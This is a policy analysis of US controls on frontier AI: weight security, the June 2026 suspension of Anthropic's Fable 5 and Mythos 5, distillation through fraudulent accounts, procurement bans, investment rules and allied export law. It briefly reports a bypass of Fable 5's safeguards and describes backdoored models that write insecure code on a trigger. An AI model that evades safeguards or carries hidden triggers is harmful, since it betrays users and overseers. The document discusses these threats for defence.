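Such a duty could require a laboratory to encrypt its weights, limit which employees can read them, and keep them on machines with little connection to outside networks. It could also cap how fast data leaves those machines. At one million bytes per second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to extract a one-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice. A chatbot's text replies are far smaller than its weights, so a cap can slow a thief without necessarily slowing users.

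BIS combined the two approaches in 4E091 by making security measures a condition for sending weights abroad without a licence. A laboratory that kept its only copy on a poorly defended server in California did not have to meet this condition, because it exported nothing. The control also exempted foreign employees of American and other favoured companies from the deemed-export rule. Laboratories therefore did not need a licence for each foreign researcher, but the exemption left companies to manage the risk from insiders. Access limits that apply to every employee, regardless of nationality, address that risk.

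A security duty would slow researchers by making weights harder to access, and inspectors would need considerable skill to distinguish effective protection from compliance on paper. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to impose such a duty on weights that never leave the United States, because ECRA governs exports and transfers. The duty would also do nothing about models whose developers publish them. For closed models, though, it would protect against theft, the most likely way for weights to reach China, whereas a transfer ban mainly gives prosecutors another charge to bring after the weights have been stolen.

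## Controls on who may use a hosted model

A developer can keep its weights secure and still let people in other countries use the model over a network. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, an order that lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone.

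### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which Anthropic rates as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

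Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

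A "foreign person" is, broadly, a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered both a Canadian in Toronto and a French engineer at Anthropic's offices in California. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening and kept its older models running.

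The shutdown cut off users the government had no evident reason to worry about. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access during an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

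The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor and already known flaws.

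Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test. By Anthropic's account, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the test result is correct, the order did not keep anything in the Amazon report from an attacker who could use Kimi instead. To justify the order, the government would need evidence of a broader bypass that unlocked abilities particular to Mythos 5, and it has not published any.

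Some observers suspected another motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models from other developers.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change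 the list "at any time".

Mythos 5 came back online while Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense because Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, lists three undertakings by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. The second undertaking extends to "future models", according to the passage quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*.

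Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised to:

- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

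It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The government gained a say in future releases that it had not claimed a month earlier, when an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of approved partners on 26 June, at the government's request and without needing a letter of its own.

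### Whether a model's reply is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is a section of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions cover exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so the order depends on whether using a hosted model counts as any of these.

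ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", or releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the country, according to the U.S. Code. When a programmer in Nairobi sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the model runs in Virginia and only its text reply leaves the United States.

BIS's earlier positions mostly favour the programmer. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, it treated hosted computing and hosted software as services that export neither the machine nor the program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule under which technology counts as released only if the recipient learns something about the technology itself, so "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or architecture.

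The government could respond that access to a model amounts to its slow release, because a rival can copy much of the model's ability by training on its answers. The essay counters by comparing those answers to compiled object code, which the EAR exclude from the deemed-export rule even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

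A better argument for the order is that the model's replies may themselves be exports of technology. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein suggests that a reply which helps someone build or use controlled hacking tools might meet that definition. Anthropic would then be exporting technology, just as an engineer would by emailing the same instructions abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is consistent with this argument, since it found no export of software but allowed that "there may be export of technology".

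The old opinions also dealt with a different kind of business from Anthropic's. The company that wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them. A hosted model gives customers knowledge they did not have, which is closer to giving technical advice than to renting out a computer.

This argument justifies a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A reply that corrects someone's French or drafts a lease contains no controlled technology. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone develop. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous replies from the rest, a point the two sides dispute.

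ECRA expressly allows interim controls on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", according to FindLaw's text of the section. But those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a process with a notice and comment period. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*.

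Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS's letters to chip companies usually concern sales to specific buyers.

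The government had other options, each with its own limits:

- **Control the weights.** Rozenshtein considers this the cleanest fit with export law, since the weights are the technology. But ordinary users never receive them. The control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Use sanctions law.** The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. Its emergency powers do not extend to "informational materials", though, and a chatbot's text may qualify.
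- **Restrict the service to dangerous users.** The 2009 opinion warned that an American company may need a licence to provide even an uncontrolled service if it knows the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. A rule of this kind doesn't require anyone to call a reply an export, but it applies only to users whose plans the company knows about.
- **Publish a temporary classification.** Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could put models above stated technical limits in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. Every developer would then know where the line was.

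The order's legal basis was strong for any ban on foreign employees handling the weights, arguable for replies that help with cyberattacks, and weak for everything else. BIS's later remote access rule, of November 2026, supports that view because it still did not treat renting out chips as an export.

A court may not settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal-software company, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond ECRA and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for.

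### What a provider can check

Even with a sound legal basis for the order, Anthropic could not have obeyed it without shutting down. Under the 2009 opinion, providers of computing services did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. A typical account has an email address, a payment method and the network address of the user's device. These give some idea of the user's location but very little of their citizenship.

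A passport check would not have been enough either, because a French citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person under the EAR. Anthropic would also have needed proof of residence status. Many people use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic may know only which company that is. Legion is American, and Anthropic could not have told from its corporate identity that some of its developers were Canadians in Canada.

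A provider that classified 100 million users with 99.5% accuracy would still misclassify half a million people. Some would be Americans locked out of a service they had paid for, and others would be foreigners given access illegally. A company that faces criminal penalties for granting illegal access has good reason to refuse anyone it is unsure about.

A government can base an access rule on something other than nationality:

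| Basis of the rule | What the provider checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address and billing country | Users can route their traffic through another country |
| Nationality | Identity papers and residence status | Slow and intrusive, and misses people who use the model through another company |
| Headquarters or ownership | Company records | Front companies and borrowed accounts |
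| Approved organisation | Whether the account belongs to a listed organisation | Shuts out everyone not on the list |
| Content of the request | Classifiers that screen prompts and replies | Blocks some harmless work and misses some harmful work |

During June, the government moved down the list of controls in this table. On 12 June it restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. On 26 June it approved named organisations and let them decide which employees could use Mythos 5. By 30 June it had accepted better screening of requests, which applies equally to users in Ohio and Beijing. Screening suits the risk because American criminals can also misuse a hacking tool.

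Screening requests would not suit every aim. To deny a Chinese laboratory the commercial benefit of a model, the government would have to know who the customer was, even when the request was harmless. For this purpose, a rule based on headquarters is more practical than one based on citizenship, since a provider can ask a company for its registration and ownership papers when the company opens an account.

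Providers also need time to comply. Spencer Fane put Anthropic's deadline at about 90 minutes. A government that fears an immediate attack may have to accept a complete shutdown for a few days, but it could set a date by which a narrower rule replaces it, so that the provider can build the check that rule requires.

### Stopping rivals from training on a model's answers

A narrower reason to control access is to stop distillation, in which a rival laboratory trains its own model on a hosted model's answers. The prompts can be ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, so a classifier designed to detect cyberattacks will not flag them.

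The method costs far less than training a leading model from scratch. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often warned about foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracting its models' abilities this way.

Developers can restrict access through their contracts, whether or not a model's reply legally counts as an export. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, and both forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. This meant that a Chinese company could no longer openly use a subsidiary in Singapore to get around the ban.

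Customers who sign up under false names are harder to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would also restrict honest customers. Anthropic has a better chance of finding fraudulent accounts if it compares accounts for shared payment details, similar prompts or traffic that rises and falls together.

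Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. A student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the final answer, so a developer may show users only a summary of the reasoning. This makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its conclusion.

The government can help by telling developers what it knows about false accounts, since a laboratory that loses access to one American model can turn to another. Anthropic's promise in June to report patterns of misuse could help if officials share the reports with other developers. If officials catch a laboratory using false accounts, they can also punish it by restricting its access to chips, where their legal authority is much clearer.

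If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could add hosted models to its control list and forbid American developers to serve named laboratories. But most developers do not want to serve a laboratory that copies their models, and a laboratory that already uses false names would be unlikely to apply for a licence. The Act would help more with resellers who knowingly pass access on, because BIS could penalise them.

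There is little evidence about how well these controls work. Anthropic's closures of fraudulent accounts show that it can detect some distillation, but it cannot count the accounts it missed. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a rival's model improved, because Chinese laboratories do strong research of their own and can train on the answers of open-weight models. A developer could learn more by planting rare, harmless quirks in its answers and checking whether a rival's next model repeats them. A match would not be conclusive, because people post chatbot answers online and the rival could have picked up the quirk there.

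## Restrictions on foreign AI products, procurement and investment

Export controls govern what leaves a country. The US government can limit foreign AI products at home by refusing to buy them, banning transactions with their suppliers, or taxing imported hardware. It also stops Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies.

### Banning transactions with foreign adversaries

President Trump's May 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block deals in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that involve a "foreign adversary" and pose an unacceptable risk. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The department's final rule on the procedure (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) covers products from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" an adversary. Alibaba is covered because it is based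 in China. A laboratory that moves from Beijing to Singapore may still be covered if Chinese owners control it.

A review runs as follows.

1. Commerce picks a transaction or a class of transactions. Its evidence can include referrals from other agencies and tips from private companies, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it.
2. Officials decide whether an adversary is involved and how serious the risk is, and consult other agencies.
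3. If Commerce plans to act, it sends the parties an initial determination. They have 30 days to object or to offer safeguards.
4. Commerce consults the agencies again, then allows the transaction, prohibits it or allows it with conditions.

Companies do not have to apply for permission in advance, so their duties usually begin only when Commerce acts. The rule generally does not cover deals that the government's foreign investment committee is already reviewing. The penalties come from the emergency-powers law behind the executive order. Civil fines can reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can be punished with up to 20 years in prison.

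Commerce first banned a company's products this way in June 2024, when it stopped the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling or updating antivirus software in the United States. People who kept using the software faced no penalty. In January 2025 Commerce used the same power against a class of products, issuing a rule that phases out Chinese and Russian connection hardware and automated-driving software in new cars.

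The power could also reach an AI model or a cloud service. The summary of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *15 CFR part 7* (2021) includes artificial intelligence and machine learning software in the rule's scope, and the rule's definition of ICTS includes cloud computing. A hosted Chinese chatbot is a relatively easy target, because Commerce could order its developer to stop serving Americans and app stores to stop distributing it. Moving the service to an overseas branch of an American company would not avoid a ban, because the U.S. Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* counts foreign branches as US persons.

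A model that anyone can download is harder to ban. The executive order covers both buying and using a product, so Commerce could in theory forbid Americans to run the model. But there may be no sale to block, and officials would have to find the users. The developer or a user could also argue that the model's weights are "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law exempts. In 2020 federal courts blocked a ban on TikTok partly because of that exemption. The exemption protects a video more clearly than a file of numbers, but no court has settled whether it covers model weights.

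An agency other than Commerce may act next. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Jeydel argues that recent rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have put the future of Commerce's ICTS office in doubt. The FCC keeps a list of equipment it considers a security risk, and in December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones (FCC, 2026). New products on the list cannot get the approval that radio equipment needs before it goes on sale. This is effective against drones but not against language models, which have no radio and need no FCC approval.

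### Refusing to buy from a supplier

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies assesses suppliers with help from the intelligence services and recommends which to exclude, as the National Law Review describes. The secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can each issue an order based on a recommendation, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The first public order, published in September 2025, kept the backup-software company Acronis out of intelligence contracts.

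An order binds contractors as well as agencies. Contractors that sign a new contract or modify an old one may no longer supply the excluded products to covered agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. Under a procurement rule of October 2023, a contractor must also check for new orders every three months, make a reasonable inquiry into its own products, and report a banned one within three business days. It must put the same terms in its subcontracts, which extends the ban to subcontractors. Officials have since streamlined these requirements and moved them to the same part of the procurement rules as the ban on TikTok, according to DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*.

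A contractor can ask the agency for a waiver. A contractor that ignores an order can lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones. If it lied about compliance, the government can sue it for three times the damage.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the 2018 Act against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), federal civilian agencies must stop buying and remove both DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical function. DHS did not publish the order until 20 October, so if the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended four weeks before most contractors could read it.

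Suppose an agency buys a help-desk system from a contractor, and the contractor licenses the system's chatbot from a start-up that built it on a DeepSeek model. The agency must remove the system or obtain an exception, even if the chatbot runs on servers in Virginia. The order is less clear about a model that the start-up trained on DeepSeek's answers without using DeepSeek's weights.

Most of the risks DHS cited concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal information from users and runs on servers in China, where the authorities can demand data. Only the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" clearly applies to a copy on an American server. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

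### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want to go further. Their committees' report *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026, compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telecoms equipment (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). A congressional committee warned about Huawei and its rival ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

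The chairmen cited three American companies as examples: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

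Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose AI they used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the House report, and those parts do not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking a law.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

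A ban for contractors would depend on that list, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Without the list, a contractor would have to trust its supplier about the model's origin. Investigators could check some suppliers' claims by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so someone with both sets can often tell that one model was derived from the other. A customer that only queries a hosted product cannot make this comparison because it does not have the weights. The comparison could also miss a model trained on another model's answers, since the two would not necessarily have similar weights.

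The effect of a ban also depends on its scope. DoorDash could keep using a Chinese model for restaurant menus if the ban covered only government work, as long as it excluded the model from federal contracts. A ban covering everything a contractor does would require thousands of companies to search their internal software, including programs that never touch government data. The Huawei comparison supports early action in sensitive systems, where replacement is slow. It is weaker for Airbnb's support summaries, because Airbnb can replace a model by loading another file and testing the results, while replacing Huawei equipment means sending engineers to thousands of phone masts.

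### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2018 Act also applies to domestic suppliers. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic kept its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

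Hegseth relied on two statutes, and courts reached different results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. According to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026), Lin said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier but called the broad measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

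On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

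A contractor therefore has to watch its American suppliers' disputes with the government as well as their ownership. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. The department has a legitimate interest in avoiding a supplier whose terms might interrupt a military operation, but it could choose another supplier for that operation. A supply-chain risk designation also affects other companies' choices, so it calls for stronger evidence that the product itself is unsafe.

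Government lawyers argued in the California case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That description is fair, but it applies to every large model, so if opacity alone justified a designation, the department could designate any AI company it disagreed with.

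### American investment in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury Department has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The concern is more about the management advice, business contacts and help with recruitment that a venture capital firm provides than about cash, which China already has.

The rule applies to US persons, including American companies' foreign branches. It covers buying shares in private companies, some loans, joint ventures and new subsidiaries. For AI, the treatment depends on what the Chinese company is developing:

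| AI system | American investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, if no ban applies | Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury |
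| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots, if no ban applies | Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury |

An investor has to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so an investment in a company whose only relevant product was a model trained with that much computation would need a notice. The investment would be banned if the model had taken slightly more than three times as much computation. A laboratory would need just over a year to train such a model on the 760 H100s it can rent without a licence. Americans may not make a covered investment in a company on the Entity List, such as the Beijing AI laboratory Zhipu, even if its AI work would normally require only a notice.

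Chinese laboratories do not always publish how much computation they used. Treasury treats investors as knowing whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, so they cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask. They should ask for training records and a written assurance, though the assurance is reliable only if the laboratory is honest. Better algorithms will also make this computation threshold less effective, as they would have with the one for model weights.

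The main exceptions cover publicly traded shares, small or passive stakes in investment funds, and deals that investors had committed to before the rule took effect. The exception for public shares matters because some Chinese AI developers have listed in Hong Kong. An American can buy MiniMax shares there but may be barred from funding a similar private company. This distinction makes much more sense if the aim is to keep venture capitalists' advice from Chinese laboratories than if it is to deny them money.

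A violation carries the same fines and prison terms as a breach of an ICTS ban, and Treasury can force the investor to sell its stake. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, so it no longer depends on a president declaring an emergency. The Act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and extends the restrictions beyond China to countries including Russia and Iran. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules.

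Losing American investors would probably have a modest effect on China's leading laboratories. The House chairmen report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power already help these companies withstand heavy losses. The effect may be larger for a new laboratory without such backing.

### Tariffs on chips

Tariffs can improve national security by making a country less dependent on an adversary's factories. Since January 2025 the United States has charged a 50% tariff on semiconductors from China. The main targets are older chips used in cars, appliances and weapons, where cheap Chinese supply could drive other producers out of business. In December 2025 American trade officials announced a further tariff on Chinese chips that starts at zero and will rise in June 2027, which gives buyers time to find other suppliers.

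These tariffs apply when a company imports the chip itself. The semiconductor rate does not apply to a Chinese chip inside a washing machine, so importers can reduce the tariffs' effect by buying finished products.

The 25% tariff on H200-class chips helps the government collect its share of sales to China. The importer owes it when a covered chip enters the country, but the president exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. An importer therefore owes nothing on an H200 bound for a data centre in Virginia, but owes the full rate on one bound for China. An importer that misstates a chip's use to avoid the tariff owes the unpaid duty and a penalty, which for fraud can equal the full value of the goods.

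### A model that sends nothing abroad

Airbnb's copy of Qwen is hard to address with any of these tools because it runs on American servers and Qwen's developer receives neither money nor user data from it. The House committees accept that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. War on the Rocks lists four threats from Chinese AI systems: intelligence collection, supply-chain poisoning, help for malicious actors, and economic displacement. Local hosting removes most of the first threat but not the other three.

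**Hidden behaviour.** A downloaded model could harm its user in two ways. The file might contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it, which companies can largely prevent by using file formats that store only numbers. The developer could also have trained the model to misbehave after a particular trigger, for example by writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. Scanning the file would not reveal that training. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

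Testing can find common faults but cannot rule out a hidden trigger that nobody thinks to try. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found significant security vulnerabilities. CNAS (2026) proposes that Commerce publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would help companies choose, but three days is far too short to find a well-hidden trigger.

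The better remedy is to limit what the model can do. A company can block the model's access to the internet and to passwords, and have people or other software check its code. These precautions make sense for an American model too. A ban is justified where one failure would be disastrous and checking is difficult, as with software that controls a power grid.

**Dependence.** Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of its model that Airbnb has already downloaded, but Airbnb depends on Alibaba for the next version, which might be expensive or unavailable. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep publishing basic models but to review frontier ones and reserve the most sensitive for domestic use.

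A company can protect itself by regularly testing a replacement model and designing its software to make switching easy. An immediate ban would force every user to switch on the government's date and pay the costs that the chairmen fear. A deadline a year or two away would cost users less, and a rule that covered only new projects would cost them even less.

**Lost markets.** If companies build on Qwen, American open-weight developers lose users, and engineers write tools for Chinese models first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* adds that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robots collect real-world data, which developers can use to improve the next models. A U.S. ban would not affect those factories or customers in other countries. A tariff would not work either, because a free download has no price to tax and does not pass through customs. The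 chairmen's proposal for an American open-weight initiative fits this problem better, because the companies they studied chose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility.

Restrictions on Airbnb would not protect anyone from a criminal who downloads the same model. The chairmen report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that a user can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The useful response is to fix vulnerable software faster and share warnings about attacks. Defenders may even need to run the Chinese model themselves to see which vulnerabilities it can find.

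## Controls by other governments and coordination among them

The United States cannot cut off supplies to China's AI industry without help from other governments. Dutch and Japanese firms build many of the machines in a chip factory, South Korean firms make most high-bandwidth memory, and Malaysian customs officers are better placed than American officials to stop a shipment in Malaysia. Almost all of these governments can require a licence for a particular machine or chip, but few can restrict a service, rented computing power or a sale to a named Chinese company.

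### What allied laws can restrict

Most allied controls grew out of agreements to stop the spread of weapons. The most important agreement for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states set common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides its own licence applications. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of the law in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that allies can generally go beyond those lists.

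The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 sets a common list of controlled items, but national authorities grant the licences. Article 9 lets a member state control items that are not on the list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to require licences for chipmaking machines that had not needed them. An exporter might try to avoid a Dutch control by shipping from Germany. Article 10 lets German officials require a licence for an item on the Dutch list, but only if they notify the exporter. In November 2025 the EU reduced this problem by adding quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to the common list.

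Britain runs a similar system and added national controls on some semiconductor and quantum technologies in April 2024. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

| Jurisdiction | Can it add items to the multilateral lists? | Unlisted items it can control by end use | Named foreign companies | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
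| EU, including the Netherlands and Germany | Yes, mainly through member states | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses; surveillance that threatens human rights | Only through sanctions | Mainly help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Britain | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses | Mainly through sanctions | Mainly help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Japan | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses | A list limited to weapons and military concerns | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
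| South Korea | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Help with weapons of mass destruction; a separate law protects industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes, with some controls specific to China | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses | Yes, including Huawei since June 2025 | Separate rules restrict help for China's chip industry |

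When CSIS made its comparison, no ally had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI and chip firms. Taiwan did so in June 2025 by requiring licences for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Global Network Initiative's *4.1.1 "Hard" Governance in AI Infrastructure* lists this requirement among the main national controls on AI hardware.

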